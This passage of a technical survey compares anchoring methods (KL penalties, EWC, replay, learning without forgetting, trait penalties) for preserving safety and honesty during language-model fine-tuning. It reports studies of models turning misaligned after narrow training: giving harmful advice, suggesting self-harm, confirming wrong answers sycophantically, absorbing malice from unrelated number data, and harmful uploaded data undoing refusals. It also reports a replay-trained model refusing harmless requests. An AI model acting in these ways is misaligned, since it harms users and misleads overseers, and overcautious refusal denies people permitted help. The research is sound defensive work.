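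### How learning from one's own samples acts as an anchor

Unlike supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning trains the model on its own responses and makes its wrong responses less likely. To separate the effects of these two features, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four algorithms on the chemistry questions, one for each combination. The two that trained the model on its own responses caused little forgetting, whether or not they also used wrong answers, while the two that used outside responses caused more.

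Suppose a model gives three correct responses to a question with probabilities of 40%, 8% and 2%, and wrong responses the other half of the time. If training keeps only the correct samples, it moves the model toward 80%, 16% and 4%. This new policy preserves the relative odds of the correct responses, and its reverse KL from the old policy is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, the smallest possible for a policy that is always correct.

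Suppose a supervised dataset contains only the third response, perhaps because its author prefers that style. A model that imitates it perfectly moves 3.9 nats from its starting point but is no more accurate than the other policy. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) proves for a simple linear classifier that fitting such preferences can disrupt earlier learning even when every training label is correct.

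Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, repeatedly updating a policy with a reward of 0 or 1 leads to the fully rewarded policy closest to the starting one. The proof assumes a mathematically regular family of policies, which neural networks generally do not form, so it explains why networks tend towards this result but does not guarantee that they reach it.

The formula for the KL-penalised optimum gives the same result as β approaches zero. The implicit anchor selects the nearest of the equally rewarded policies, but it never gives up reward to stay close. If the reward favours guessing, the nearest fully rewarded policy is one that always guesses. Training the assistant on its own samples can therefore protect its honesty from accidental change, but not from a reward that works against honesty.

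In the two-behaviour model of Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, described earlier, mixing old examples into supervised training data lets the old behaviour decline only to those examples' share of the data.

Reverse KL training damages the old behaviour only where it overlaps with the new one, and the damage shrinks exponentially as the two move apart. But this result holds only when the target includes the old behaviour, so it does not cover a reward that would remove that behaviour.

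### Results that do not fit

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, agree that learning from a model's own samples reduces forgetting, but they found that forgetting was less closely tied to KL. They trained Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge and arithmetic. Supervised fine-tuning on general knowledge lowered the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's performance on other tasks, including refusing harmful requests, by 38.5 points. GRPO caused no such loss and improved the model more on general knowledge. Removing GRPO's explicit KL penalty made little difference, except when Llama models learned to follow instructions.

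Across two smaller models, KL on the new task had a correlation of only 0.52 with forgetting, so it accounted for about 27% of the variation in forgetting. Training a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on its own correct answers produced a smaller KL than training it on a larger model's answers (39 versus 48), but more forgetting (34.6 points versus 28.9).

That first result fits the theory poorly. The initial model's correct answers are samples from the nearest fully accurate policy, so training on them should have changed the model very little. The model probably learned the particular answers in its fixed dataset instead of the distribution they came from. Generating new answers at the start of each pass through the data greatly reduced forgetting, which suggests that the samples need to be refreshed as the model changes. In a simulation, Chen and colleagues also found that even reinforcement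 learning starts to cause forgetting when the new behaviour is far from anything the model already does.

Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, found that a model trained with reinforcement learning retained more old ability than a supervised one, even though its KL from the base model was larger. They attribute the better retention to the model's internal structure, which preserved about 68% of the attention heads that the base model used for the task, compared with 52% after supervised training. The study covers only one 3-billion-parameter model, and its reinforcement learning started from the supervised model. They also measured KL on retention tasks, so the result does not directly test the relationship that Shenfeld and colleagues found using KL on the new task.

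*Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) reports a similar mismatch with a different measure of distance. Two models had drifted by almost exactly the same amount, but one retained 83% of its earlier performance and the other 95%. The paper suggests that retention depends on where training changes the model, as well as how far the model moves.

Better-tuned supervised training poses the strongest challenge to the role of a model's own samples in limiting forgetting. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, revisited experiments from two groups, including Chen and colleagues' most severe case of forgetting under supervised fine-tuning. On a tool-use task, a lower learning rate and smaller batches reduced new-task accuracy by 1.03 points but preserved 9.27 points more on earlier abilities. In the general-knowledge experiment with the 8-billion-parameter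 Llama model, supervised fine-tuning with suitable settings matched GRPO's new-task accuracy with essentially no forgetting.

Chen and colleagues had also tried a lower learning rate and found that the model learned too little. Smaller batches may explain the difference, because they give the model more updates from the same data.

These results show that a model can retain its abilities without learning from its own samples. They are consistent with the idea that distance matters, because smaller steps probably leave the model closer to where it started. Joshi and colleagues also tested self-distillation, in which a copy of the model sees the example answer and guides the model's own attempts. This method was less sensitive to the settings, but the model could also lose a lot of old ability for a small gain if the researchers chose settings only by new-task accuracy.

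A model that learns from its own samples may still forget. In experiments with robot models, *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) found that avoiding forgetting also required a large pretrained model and low-rank adaptation.

### Memory and computing costs

The methods also differ in what a developer has to store and compute. The table gives rough figures for a model with 8 billion weights, at two bytes per stored number:

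| Method | Extra storage | Extra computing |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty toward a reference | 16 GB for the reference | One pass of the reference over every new response |
| Learning without forgetting | 16 GB for the old model, or its saved outputs | One pass of the old model over the new data |
| Dark experience replay | Old examples and their logits | A forward and a backward pass for every replayed example |
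| EWC | 32 GB for old weights and Fisher values | A pass over the old data beforehand, then a simple calculation per weight at each update |

According to *Continuous Learning in Single-Incremental-Task Scenarios* (2018), EWC's preparation takes one forward and one backward pass per old example. After that, computing the penalty takes no further passes through the network. But Luo and colleagues argue that importance values are difficult to collect and maintain when training is spread over many machines, which is why CPO uses only the distance each weight moved.

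A KL penalty on the policy's own samples needs the reference model throughout training, because those samples keep changing. With low-rank adaptation, the reference takes almost no extra storage, since switching off the added weights restores the original model. Learning without forgetting uses fixed inputs, so a developer can run the old model once and save its outputs.

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, saved logits take up 200 kilobytes per token, so a thousand answers of 100 tokens each would fill 20 GB. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) avoids both saved logits and a second model. It has the latest version of the model answer a small set of old prompts, then adds the answers that score well to the ordinary training data. The selection matters, because replaying low-scoring answers worked worse than replaying the original examples.

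Anyone who downloads a released model can use it as a reference policy. But to cover honesty directly, a KL penalty, like EWC, needs prompts on which the original model behaves honestly.

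## Experiments on keeping safety training and limiting misalignment

Several groups tested how anchors affect safety behaviour in 2025 and 2026. Some measured whether fine-tuned models still refused harmful requests, and others measured whether training on a narrow set of bad examples made a model harmful in general. Most also measured how much the protection reduced new learning.

### Refusals after harmless fine-tuning

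Alssum and colleagues studied the case of a company that lets customers fine-tune its model on their own data. They first gave LLaMA2-7B safety training on 10,000 requests. Half were harmful and came with refusals. The other half only sounded harmful and were included to discourage needless refusals. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on harmless data for school mathematics, classifying film reviews or writing code.

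Afterwards they sent the model harmful requests from three public collections, and another model judged the answers. Each cell in the table gives the share of unsafe answers, followed by the score on the new task:

| Method | Mathematics | Film reviews | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 66.0% / 24.8 | 6.2% / 95.4 | 46.4% / 20.7 |
| EWC | 44.8% / 23.8 | 1.6% / 92.2 | 8.7% / 8.5 |
| Learning without forgetting | 2.7% / 20.4 | 2.1% / 94.5 | 4.3% / 18.9 |
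| Dark experience replay | 0.5% / 22.0 | 0.7% / 94.4 | 0.5% / 18.9 |
| A-GEM | 0.9% / 22.6 | 1.6% / 95.4 | 0.4% / 20.7 |

Like replay, A-GEM keeps a store of safety examples. When an update would increase the loss on those examples, A-GEM removes the part of the update that would cause the increase.

With EWC, the model learned mathematics nearly as well as it did without protection, but it then gave unsafe answers to almost half of the harmful requests. After training on coding with EWC, it was much safer but had lost more than half of its coding score.

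Poor tuning could explain part of this. The paper doesn't report the value of λ or any search for a good one, and the general training settings were the same for every task. If λ was also the same, it may have been too small for mathematics and too large for coding. A larger λ might well have prevented the poor result in mathematics.

The coding result is harder to explain by the choice of λ, because learning without forgetting beat EWC on both safety and coding. A smaller λ would presumably have improved EWC's coding score but allowed more unsafe answers, and a larger one would have done the reverse, so probably no λ would have matched learning without forgetting on both. A better estimate of the Fisher values might have helped more, since EWC gives little protection to near-certain behaviour such as a trained refusal.

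Learning without forgetting penalizes changes only on the customer's own inputs, so it uses no safety examples, yet it still did well. However, it lowered the mathematics score more than the other methods did. The drop was larger on another model, Mistral-7B, where the score fell from 49.8 to 36.6, while replay kept it at 48.2 and was also safer.

### Harmful examples among the new data

Customers may also upload harmful examples, whether by accident or on purpose. Alssum and colleagues replaced part of the mathematics data with harmful requests and answers that complied with them. The table shows the share of unsafe answers after training:

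| Harmful share of the data | No protection | Learning without forgetting | Dark experience replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 76.7% | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| 20% | 83.3% | 55.6% | 3.5% |
| 30% | 84.8% | 59.9% | 4.8% |

Learning without forgetting collapsed between 10% and 20%. Alssum and colleagues attribute this to the known difficulty of copying an old model's behaviour on data very unlike its training data. It may also have collapsed because the penalty and the harmful examples push the model in opposite directions on the same inputs, so the penalty holds only until the harmful examples outweigh it. Replay trains the model on separate harmful requests paired with refusals, which keep pulling it back towards refusing.

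The collapse may also have started earlier than the table suggests. For learning without forgetting, the paper reports identical shares of unsafe answers with 10% harmful data and with none, on all three tasks. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, so one set of figures may be a copying error.

A-GEM had the best results on harmless data, but its rate of unsafe answers rose to 16.6% after training on mathematics data containing 10% harmful examples. Alssum and colleagues did not test EWC on harmful data.

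Replay needed few stored safety examples. When 10% of the fine-tuning data was harmful, 50 stored examples kept unsafe answers at 3.5%, compared with 2.3% for the usual 250. But after the same training, the model with replay was overcautious. It refused 14.4% of harmless requests that merely sounded harmful, compared with 3.0% for learning without forgetting and 1.3% for no protection. The paper doesn't report this rate for the model before fine-tuning, so replay may have either preserved existing overcaution or caused it. The second is plausible because the stored examples contained only refusals.

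### KL penalties against emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of flawed examples can make it behave harmfully on unrelated topics. Betley and colleagues discovered this effect, called emergent misalignment, in 2025. After they trained a model to write code with hidden security flaws, it began to answer everyday questions harmfully, for example by suggesting self-harm.

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested whether a KL penalty can prevent emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 5,400 subtly harmful answers in one of four fields: medicine, law, security or programming. The penalty compared the fine-tuned model with the original on the same examples.

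They then asked the model eight open-ended questions on other subjects, each in three formats, and GPT-4o-mini scored the answers. An answer counted as misaligned if it was coherent but scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment. The researchers also asked new questions from the training field and counted misaligned answers to these as successful learning. Harmful medical advice stands in here for any narrow behaviour that a customer wants and the original model would avoid.

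For the model trained on medical data, the results depended on the strength of the penalty as follows:

| β | Misaligned answers to general questions | Misaligned answers to medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 19.75% | 51.73% |
| 0.01 | 15.38% | 53.43% |
| 0.03 | 10.25% | 52.53% |
| 0.1 | 1.58% | 35.77% |
| 0.3 | 0.00% | 6.60% |
| 1 | 0.00% | 0.79% |

At β = 0.03, the penalty halved general misalignment without reducing the intended learning. At β = 0.1, the value Kaczér and colleagues used in their main comparison, it removed 92% of general misalignment and about a third of the intended learning. In the other three fields, the same β removed at least 90% of general misalignment but also about half or more of the intended learning.

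The penalty applied only to the training examples, so it did not act directly on answers to the general questions. It probably helped with those questions because the same internal change produces harmful answers in both settings. Kaczér and colleagues cite evidence that a small number of internal features can account for emergent misalignment.

Most of the figures come from single runs, so small differences mean little. Two runs on legal data at β = 0.1 gave general misalignment of 2.21% and 2.96%.

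LDIFS, which penalizes changes to internal features, had almost no effect on general misalignment at any strength from 0.01 to 1. It did not slow the intended learning either, so the penalty was probably too weak in these runs to test the method fairly. Alssum and colleagues' version of learning without forgetting also penalizes internal changes, and it preserved refusals well when the new data were harmless.

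### A task that contradicts the old behaviour

Kaczér and colleagues also tested whether the penalty interferes with learning harmless new skills. They wrote algebra problems in which the symbols change meaning. In one version, the plus and multiplication signs swap meanings, so 4 + 2 equals 8. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model reached between 30% and 38% accuracy on three such versions. With a KL penalty at β = 0.1, it scored 0%, 1% and 0%, the same as before training. When the symbols kept their usual meanings, the model scored 48% with the penalty and 37% after ordinary fine-tuning.

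The original model is almost certain that 4 + 2 is 6, so giving any other answer adds a lot of KL. Even so, a complete failure at this β is surprising. Suppose the original model gives the answer 8 a probability of one in a million, and the answer is a single token. If *p* is its probability after training, the combined loss is

−log p + 0.1 · D(π ‖ π_ref).

This sum is smallest when *p* is about 0.69, so the best compromise is to give the new answer most of the time.

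The calculation counts each of the two terms once per token. The penalty may have been stronger in practice, for example if the training code averaged the ordinary loss over tokens but summed the KL. One pass through the data may also have been too little training to reach the optimum. Kaczér and colleagues report this task only at β = 0.1, so the result does not show that a weaker penalty would also have prevented the model from learning the new arithmetic.

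The same penalty did not stop the model from learning to answer questions about texts in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. The original model scored 0% on exact answers, compared with 41.6% after ordinary fine-tuning and 44.6% after fine-tuning with the penalty. The answers are passages taken from the text, and the original model could presumably already find such passages in other languages, so this task extends an existing skill, unlike the redefined arithmetic, which contradicts one.

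In a small reinforcement learning test, the penalty reduced the gains from training more gradually. Training on school mathematics without a penalty raised a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 66% to 91%. Accuracy reached 88% with β at 0.1 and 78% at 0.3, but at β = 1 it fell to 61%, below its starting point. The test did not measure misalignment.

### Mixing in safe examples

A developer can also protect a model by adding safe examples to the new data. Kaczér and colleagues enlarged the training set by 5% with examples from the harmless part of WildGuardMix, a public collection of requests and answers. In one version they chose the examples at random.

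In another, they looked for examples that would best counteract misalignment. They trained models on the other fields to make them misaligned, then compared the probabilities that those models and the original gave each safe answer. The best candidates were answers that were likely under the original but unlikely under the misaligned models. Many of these were refusals, which the researchers removed because training on them made the model's answers to ordinary questions less coherent.

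The table compares the methods after training on medical data, for models with 7 and 32 billion parameters:

| Method | General misalignment, 7B | Medical misalignment, 7B | General misalignment, 32B | Medical misalignment, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 19.75% | 51.73% | 35.42% | 64.33% |
| KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 1.58% | 35.77% | 2.50% | 37.67% |
| Random safe examples, 5% | 4.42% | 52.00% | 11.33% | 59.13% |
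| Selected safe examples, 5% | 1.48% | 52.35% | 7.89% | 59.20% |

On the smaller model, the selected examples protected as well as the penalty did, without reducing the intended learning. On the larger model, the penalty protected better than the examples at these settings but reduced the intended learning much more. Raising the share of selected examples to 20% lowered the larger model's general misalignment to 1.17%, while its medical misalignment was still 58.80%. Safe examples also did not prevent the smaller model from learning the redefined arithmetic.

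The KL penalty did keep answers more coherent. Without protection, 11.2% of the smaller model's answers to general questions were incoherent after medical training. The penalty reduced this to 0.5%, while selected examples left it at 10.6% and random examples raised it to 13.3%.

Selecting the examples requires running each of a set of misaligned models over the candidates. The researchers estimate that this adds about 1% or less to training compute when a provider spreads it over many fine-tuning runs.

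### A KL penalty on alignment examples

In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion about mixing. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice and, like Kaczér and colleagues, wanted the harm to stay within medicine. To prevent it from spreading, they used about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers.

Adding these examples to the training data slightly lowered alignment on general questions. Giving them more weight raised alignment, but the model then learned less of the medical task. A KL penalty computed on the same examples gave a better trade-off between alignment and learning the task. Training on pairs of aligned and misaligned answers with direct preference optimization (DPO) worked about as well as the KL penalty.

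The two studies used similar numbers of safe examples, since 5% of 5,400 is 270, but they computed the KL on different data. Kaczér and colleagues used the harmful medical examples, where the penalty directly opposed the learning they wanted. Azarbal and colleagues used separate alignment examples, which left the model freer to change its medical answers. The quality of the safe examples also differed. Azarbal and colleagues found that mixing in a more diverse safety dataset worked better than mixing in their original one.

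A commenter on the post was surprised by the gap between the penalty and mixing, because in one case they are almost the same method. If the reference model writes the answers, the average loss on them is

−E[log π(y)] = D(π_ref ‖ π) + the entropy of π_ref

where the average is over answers *y* sampled from the reference. The entropy does not depend on the model being trained. Adding such answers to the data is therefore, on average, a forward KL penalty on those prompts, and adding more of them is like raising β. The commenter also could not see how harmless examples could make a model less aligned.

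One of the researchers replied that the reference model had not written the answers. Mixing therefore taught the model the dataset's particular patterns, while the penalty kept it close to its earlier behaviour. Some of the answers were also not very good, since they came from preference pairs, in which the preferred answer only has to be better than the rejected one. The researcher agreed that the experiment would be worth repeating with answers from the reference model.

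Kaczér and colleagues ran a similar test using answers that the original model wrote to WildGuardMix requests. With 5% of these in the medical data, general misalignment was 4.50%, compared with 4.42% for the dataset's own answers. The rates were also nearly equal for the 32-billion-parameter model (11.38% and 11.33%), but the model's own answers improved coherence at both sizes. The source of the answers may therefore explain only part of the gap that puzzled the commenter.

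Another likely cause is that a KL penalty gives the model more information per example. A written answer provides one correct token at each position, whereas a KL penalty compares the probabilities of every possible token. With only 300 examples, this extra information could make it harder for the model to fit the examples while its behavior changes on other inputs.

### How far a few examples reach

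Azarbal and colleagues also studied sycophancy, here the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. They trained a small Gemma model on problems about greatest common divisors. In some problems, the user proposed an answer, which was always correct, and asked for confirmation. The model improved at mathematics but also learned to confirm wrong answers, including ones about capital cities and medicine.

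To protect alignment, the researchers used examples in which the assistant corrects a user about a capital city. A KL penalty on these examples and a penalty on changes to internal representations both looked promising, but removing the part of each update that affected the examples gave the best trade-off. Results varied widely over six runs, so this ranking is uncertain. The capital-city examples also did not prevent sycophancy about greatest common divisors; only examples on that topic did.

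A simpler experiment by the same group shows how narrow the effect of mixed-in examples can be. They taught a small model a rule that assigned a colour to a point based on its position and an accompanying word. They then reversed the colours only for words about positive emotions. The model learned the reversal but did not apply the original rule correctly to any of the other word categories.

Adding examples with one word from another category usually restored the rule for that word and little else. Using five words from a category restored more, and some of the improvement spread to other categories. The rule was hardest to restore for words about negative emotions, perhaps because they are the closest in meaning to the words whose rule had changed. If the same holds for safety training, the behaviour most similar to the new task is most at risk, and a general set of safety examples may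 not cover it.

### Penalising one trait

When a developer knows which trait to prevent, a penalty can target that trait alone. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, tried this on subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through data that seem unrelated to it. For example, a teacher model told to love owls writes sequences of numbers. A student model trained on the numbers, but not shown the instruction, may start to prefer owls too. A teacher told to be malicious can pass on harmful behaviour in the same way.

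Before training, the researchers wrote a set of questions with candidate answers, some typical of the trait and others neutral. They used the original model's probabilities for these answers to build a single score for the trait. During training, they measured how far this score had moved. If δ is the change from the original model, the penalty is

k · [max(0, |δ| − h)]²

where *k* is its strength and *h* is a small tolerance. The model can change freely as long as its trait score stays within *h* of the original. The researchers call this corridor regularization.

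They compared it with a range of KL penalties on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using 10,000 number sequences from a malicious teacher. The figures are averages over three runs:

| Training | Misaligned answers | Accuracy on the number sequences |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 29.55% | 99.87% |
| KL, β = 0.5 | 26.29% | 99.16% |
| KL, β = 1 | 20.06% | 96.36% |
| KL, β = 1.5 | 13.58% | 93.38% |
| KL, β = 2 | 9.87% | 91.11% |
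| KL, β = 5 | 3.57% | 87.55% |
| Trait penalty | 6.45% | 99.88% |

The strongest KL penalty reduced misalignment to 3.57% but lowered accuracy by 12.3 points. The trait penalty reduced misalignment to 6.45% without lowering accuracy. By linear interpolation between the last two KL settings, a KL penalty that reduced misalignment to 6.45% would lower accuracy by about 11 points. The difference in misalignment between the trait penalty and the strongest KL penalty is within the variation between runs, but the difference in accuracy is much larger than chance would produce, judging by the differences among the weaker settings.

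The accuracy figure measures how well the student reproduces the sequences it trained on. Part of the accuracy lost under the KL penalty may therefore be weaker memorisation of those sequences, which a developer might not mind. The KL penalty discourages every departure from the original model, including the changes needed to fit the numbers. The trait penalty does not discourage fitting the numbers, and its success shows that the student could fit them almost perfectly while becoming much less malicious.

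The targeted method sometimes reduced accuracy. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it reduced the preference for owls from 17.8% to 0.6% but lowered accuracy by 4.3 points. Accuracy fell by similar amounts for the other animals.

It is also unclear how much the exact target mattered. When the researchers shuffled the labels used to build the owl score, the penalty still cut Qwen's preference for owls from 15.4% to 2.6%, almost as low as the 2.0% with the correct labels. A penalty on a random direction unrelated to the owl score only cut it to 13.0%. The correct score was clearly better at controlling the internal measure, but its advantage in controlling behaviour was much less clear.

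A trait penalty can also miss traits that nobody thought to measure. When a teacher passed on both malice and a love of owls, Liu and colleagues penalised both trait scores, which reduced misaligned answers from 43% to zero and owl preference from 21% to 2%. Large or unknown sets of traits remain untested. The model might also learn the behaviour in a way that the score does not register. Liu and colleagues cite BLOCK-EM, a 2026 method that restricted selected internal features and at first suppressed emergent misalignment, but the misalignment later returned, apparently through other internal pathways.

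### What separates the successes from the failures

During training, the most effective methods measured the behaviour they were meant to protect. Replay measured refusals of harmful requests, and the trait penalty used a score for malice. EWC also used the earlier training, but only as a fixed importance value for each weight, so it could not adjust if refusals still started to disappear.

Penalties computed on the new task's inputs worked when the old behaviour and the new task were compatible. Learning without forgetting preserved refusals during ordinary mathematics training, and the KL penalty allowed the model to learn Faroese. Both methods did worse when the new data trained the model to do the opposite of what the original model did on the same inputs. No penalty strength fully resolves such a conflict, although a weaker penalty might have let the model learn more of the redefined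 arithmetic.

One way to ease the conflict is to remove the examples that cause most of it. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on 3,000 examples from a harmless set of instructions, chosen by the size of each example's gradient. Training on the fifth of examples with the largest gradients raised the share of successful attacks on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 2.1% to 18.4%, compared with 12.7% for a random selection and 5.8% for examples with mid-sized gradients. The three selections ranked in the same order on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

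Many of the strongest examples called for very short answers, while the original models tended to write long ones, so a harmless difference in format may have caused much of the damage. In the spring picture, this method reduces the force on each weight without changing the stiffness, and it needs no safety data. Selecting the weakest examples preserved safety even better than selecting the middling ones, but scores on the new tasks were 0.8 to 1.9 points lower.

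*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) applies a stronger KL penalty to the tokens that carry the safety behaviour and lets the new task determine most of the others. It does this because, according to the paper, a KL penalty that treats every token alike fails to preserve confident refusals when it is too weak.

*Act on What You See* (2026) makes a similar choice with EWC, but reverses the usual roles by protecting a robot's earlier social behaviour while safety training teaches it to slow down or stop before a collision. The Fisher values come only from situations that are already safe, so the penalty mainly protects weights that matter in those situations and leaves other weights freer to learn the new response to danger.

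In *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combined a hard limit on weight changes with a soft penalty. They recorded the inputs to certain layers while a model refused harmful requests, and allowed only weight changes that barely affected those layers' outputs on such inputs. They also used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks internal activity into many separate features, to find features associated with refusals, and penalized changes to those features.

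On three harmless tasks, this reduced the average share of unsafe answers from 52% to 11% for Llama-2-7B and from 66% to 10% for Llama-3-8B. It was less effective on Mistral-7B, where the share fell from 64% to 24%. Each model's average accuracy on the new tasks stayed within one percentage point of its accuracy with ordinary fine-tuning, although Mistral-7B lost 3.3 points on school mathematics.

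Peng and colleagues argue that protecting weights alone cannot be enough, because a layer with unchanged weights can still receive different inputs. For the same prompt, those inputs can differ only if earlier weights have changed, so the argument applies to methods that protect only some of the weights, as theirs does, and not to methods that limit changes to all of them. In their tests, each half of the method worked well alone, and the combination worked best.

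Even the combination depended heavily on the training settings. When the researchers raised the learning rate to 0.0001, the share of unsafe answers reached 68%, compared with 80% for ordinary fine-tuning. Joshi and colleagues' results on learning rates suggest that a fair test of an anchor also needs a well-tuned run without the anchor.

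## Correcting a disposition that has been anchored

An anchor preserves the assistant's mistakes as much as its honesty. Suppose the developer now wants to train the assistant to stop claiming ignorance about medical questions it could answer, without making it less honest.

### What a correction costs

Under a KL penalty, correcting a disposition requires a large enough difference in reward. If an assistant falsely claims not to know something, the right answer becomes as likely as the false claim once its reward is higher by β times the log odds of the claim under the reference model. That difference is 4.6β if the reference model makes the claim 99% of the time, and 9.2β if it does so 99.99% of the time. When a grader's scores run from 0 to 1, the difference can be at most 1, so the right answer cannot become more likely than the false claim if β is above 0.22 in the first case or 0.11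 in the second.

With EWC, the developer has to outweigh a spring. Suppose the correction pulls a weight toward a new value with strength *c*, meaning that it adds a loss of ½*c* times the squared distance from that value. The weight then moves a fraction

c / (c + λF)

of the way. If λF is 10, a correction of strength 10 moves the weight halfway. Moving it 90% of the way takes a strength of 90, and 99% takes 990. In the Bayesian reading of EWC, *c* and λF measure new and old evidence, so a 90% correction needs nine times as much evidence as the anchor represents.

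A small correction therefore has different effects under the two penalties. Under KL, half the reward gap needed to bring a 99% habit down to 50% brings it down only to 91%, which a developer could easily mistake for failure. Twice the needed gap would bring it down to 1%. Under EWC, even a weak correction moves the weight somewhat, but each further step toward the new value adds a larger penalty than the one before.

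The penalties also differ in how they treat a very confident mistake. Take the simplest case, in which a single weight sets the log odds of the false claim, and let the correction aim to reduce the claim to 1%. With λ at 1,000, the prices are:

| Share of false claims at the start | KL: reward gap for even odds | KL: reward gap to reach 1% | Fisher value | EWC: strength for 90% of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
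| 90% | 2.2β | 6.8β | 0.09 | 810 |
| 99% | 4.6β | 9.2β | 0.0099 | 89 |
| 99.99% | 9.2β | 13.8β | 0.0001 | 0.9 |

When a model is more certain of a mistake, correcting it incurs a larger penalty under KL but a much smaller one under EWC, for the same reason that EWC gives a confident refusal little protection. The columns use different units, so they show how each penalty changes with certainty, but not which penalty is smaller. Van de Ven's comparison showed that even two values of λF are comparable only if the developers computed the Fisher information in the same way.

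### When a mistake shares weights with something good

Suppose a weight has a Fisher value of 10, of which 8 comes from honest behaviour and 2 from the false claims about medicine. With λ at 1, a correction of strength 10 moves the weight halfway to its corrected value and adds 1.0 to the loss on honest behaviour. If the developer could subtract the 2 that comes from the false claims, the weight would move 56% of the way, and the added loss on honest behaviour would rise to 1.23. The improvement is small because most of the resistance comes from the disposition worth keeping.

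EWC works better when changing a less important weight can produce the same correction. In the earlier example where the new task depended only on the sum of two weights, the unimportant weight accounted for nearly all the change. This kind of correction preserves honesty, but it works around the weight behind the mistake and leaves that weight almost unchanged. Later training that disrupts the workaround could bring the mistake back.

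A KL penalty limits how much the model's answers change, regardless of which weights produce them. If the developer computes it on ordinary unanswerable questions and leaves out the medical ones, training can use any change to the weights that corrects the medical answers and preserves the rest.

### Measuring the inability to learn

*Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues, 2018) introduced a measure of the opposite problem to forgetting, called intransigence. It is the accuracy on a new task of a reference model trained on all the data together, minus the accuracy of the model that learned the tasks in sequence. If the reference model reaches 95% and the sequential model 70%, intransigence is 0.25. A negative value means learning in sequence helped.

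They trained a small network on handwritten digits two at a time, and then asked it to choose among all ten without saying which pair a digit belonged to. In some runs, the network also saw ten stored examples of each earlier digit. The table gives average forgetting over the earlier pairs and intransigence on the last pair:

| Method | Forgetting | Intransigence | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
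| No penalty | 0.62 | 0.29 | 38.0% |
| EWC | 0.08 | 0.77 | 55.8% |
| Synaptic intelligence | 0.11 | 0.80 | 57.6% |
| No penalty, stored examples | 0.30 | 0.03 | 73.7% |
| EWC, stored examples | 0.14 | 0.22 | 79.7% |
| Synaptic intelligence, stored examples | 0.24 | 0.05 | 78.7% |
| Riemannian Walk, stored examples | 0.15 | 0.14 | 82.5% |

Without stored examples, EWC nearly eliminated forgetting, but the network could hardly recognise the last two digits. A developer who tracked only retention would have judged this a success. Storing examples probably helped so much because the network could compare new digits with old ones, which no penalty on weights trains it to do. The stored examples did not remove the trade-off. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs, adding them to EWC cut intransigence from 0.17 to −0.05 but raised forgetting from 0.03 to 0.27.

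When the network was told which pair each digit came from, EWC scored 99.3%, with forgetting and intransigence both at 0.01 or less. High intransigence therefore appears when old and new learning compete for the same outputs, not whenever a network is anchored. A correction is an extreme case of this competition because it requires a different answer to the same question. The redefined arithmetic that Kaczér and colleagues tested is closer to a correction than new digits are. Measured against ordinary fine-tuning, the KL penalty's intransigence on that task was 0.30 to 0.38, the full amount the model could have learned.

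### Releasing part of an anchor

The simplest way to allow a correction is to lower the penalty's strength temporarily. Chaudhry and colleagues' results suggest that adjusting strength alone can be a crude way to control learning and forgetting. Raising EWC's λ from 75 to 7.5 million on the digits reduced forgetting only from 0.19 to 0.13 and raised intransigence from 0.10 to 0.24, while final accuracy hardly changed. Each run kept one λ throughout, so the comparison does not show what happens when a developer lowers λ and then raises it again.

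Suppose the right medical answer earns a reward 1 higher than the false claim. Under a KL penalty with β at 0.5, the formula for the optimum predicts that the assistant still makes the false claim 93% of the time. Lowering β to 0.1 cuts this to 0.4%. But if the developer then restores β to 0.5, further training brings the false claim back to 93% unless the developer also changes the reference.

Lowering β also weakens the anchor on the model's other dispositions. If the reward mistakenly favours guessing by 0.6 on questions that have no answer, the guessing rate settles at 3% when β is 0.5 and at 80% when β is 0.1. A developer should therefore lower β only while training on rewards that measure the correction well, and check the other dispositions before raising it again.

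Replacing the reference with a corrected model avoids loosening the anchor during the main run. The developer trains a copy on the correction, tests whether the mistake is gone and the honesty worth keeping remains, and then uses the copy as the new reference. In the formula for the optimum, multiplying the reference odds by some factor has the same effect as adding β times the logarithm of that factor to the reward. Switching to a reference that makes the false claim 1% of the time instead of 99% therefore has the same effect as a reward of 9.2β, which is the amount needed for the full correction under the old reference. The reset experiments described earlier also tested new references, but they used snapshots of the policy to keep training productive, not to correct a particular disposition.

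A developer can also drop the penalty on chosen inputs. Kaczér and colleagues came close to testing this when they mixed safe examples into the training data. The examples protected the model's general behaviour without directly restraining what it learned in the target field. With selected examples, general misalignment fell by at least 92% in all four fields, while the intended change stayed above 95% of its unprotected level, far more than the KL penalty allowed. The experiment trained the model to give harmful advice, but a correction would also need to make a large change in one area and none elsewhere.

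Researchers still disagree about how well mixing works. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* examined conflicting results on Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and found that no single property of the mixed-in data explained them. Much of the disagreement came from the evaluation, because longer test prompts substantially changed the measured rate of misalignment. Kaczér and colleagues used the standard questions, so their percentages may not hold for longer conversations.

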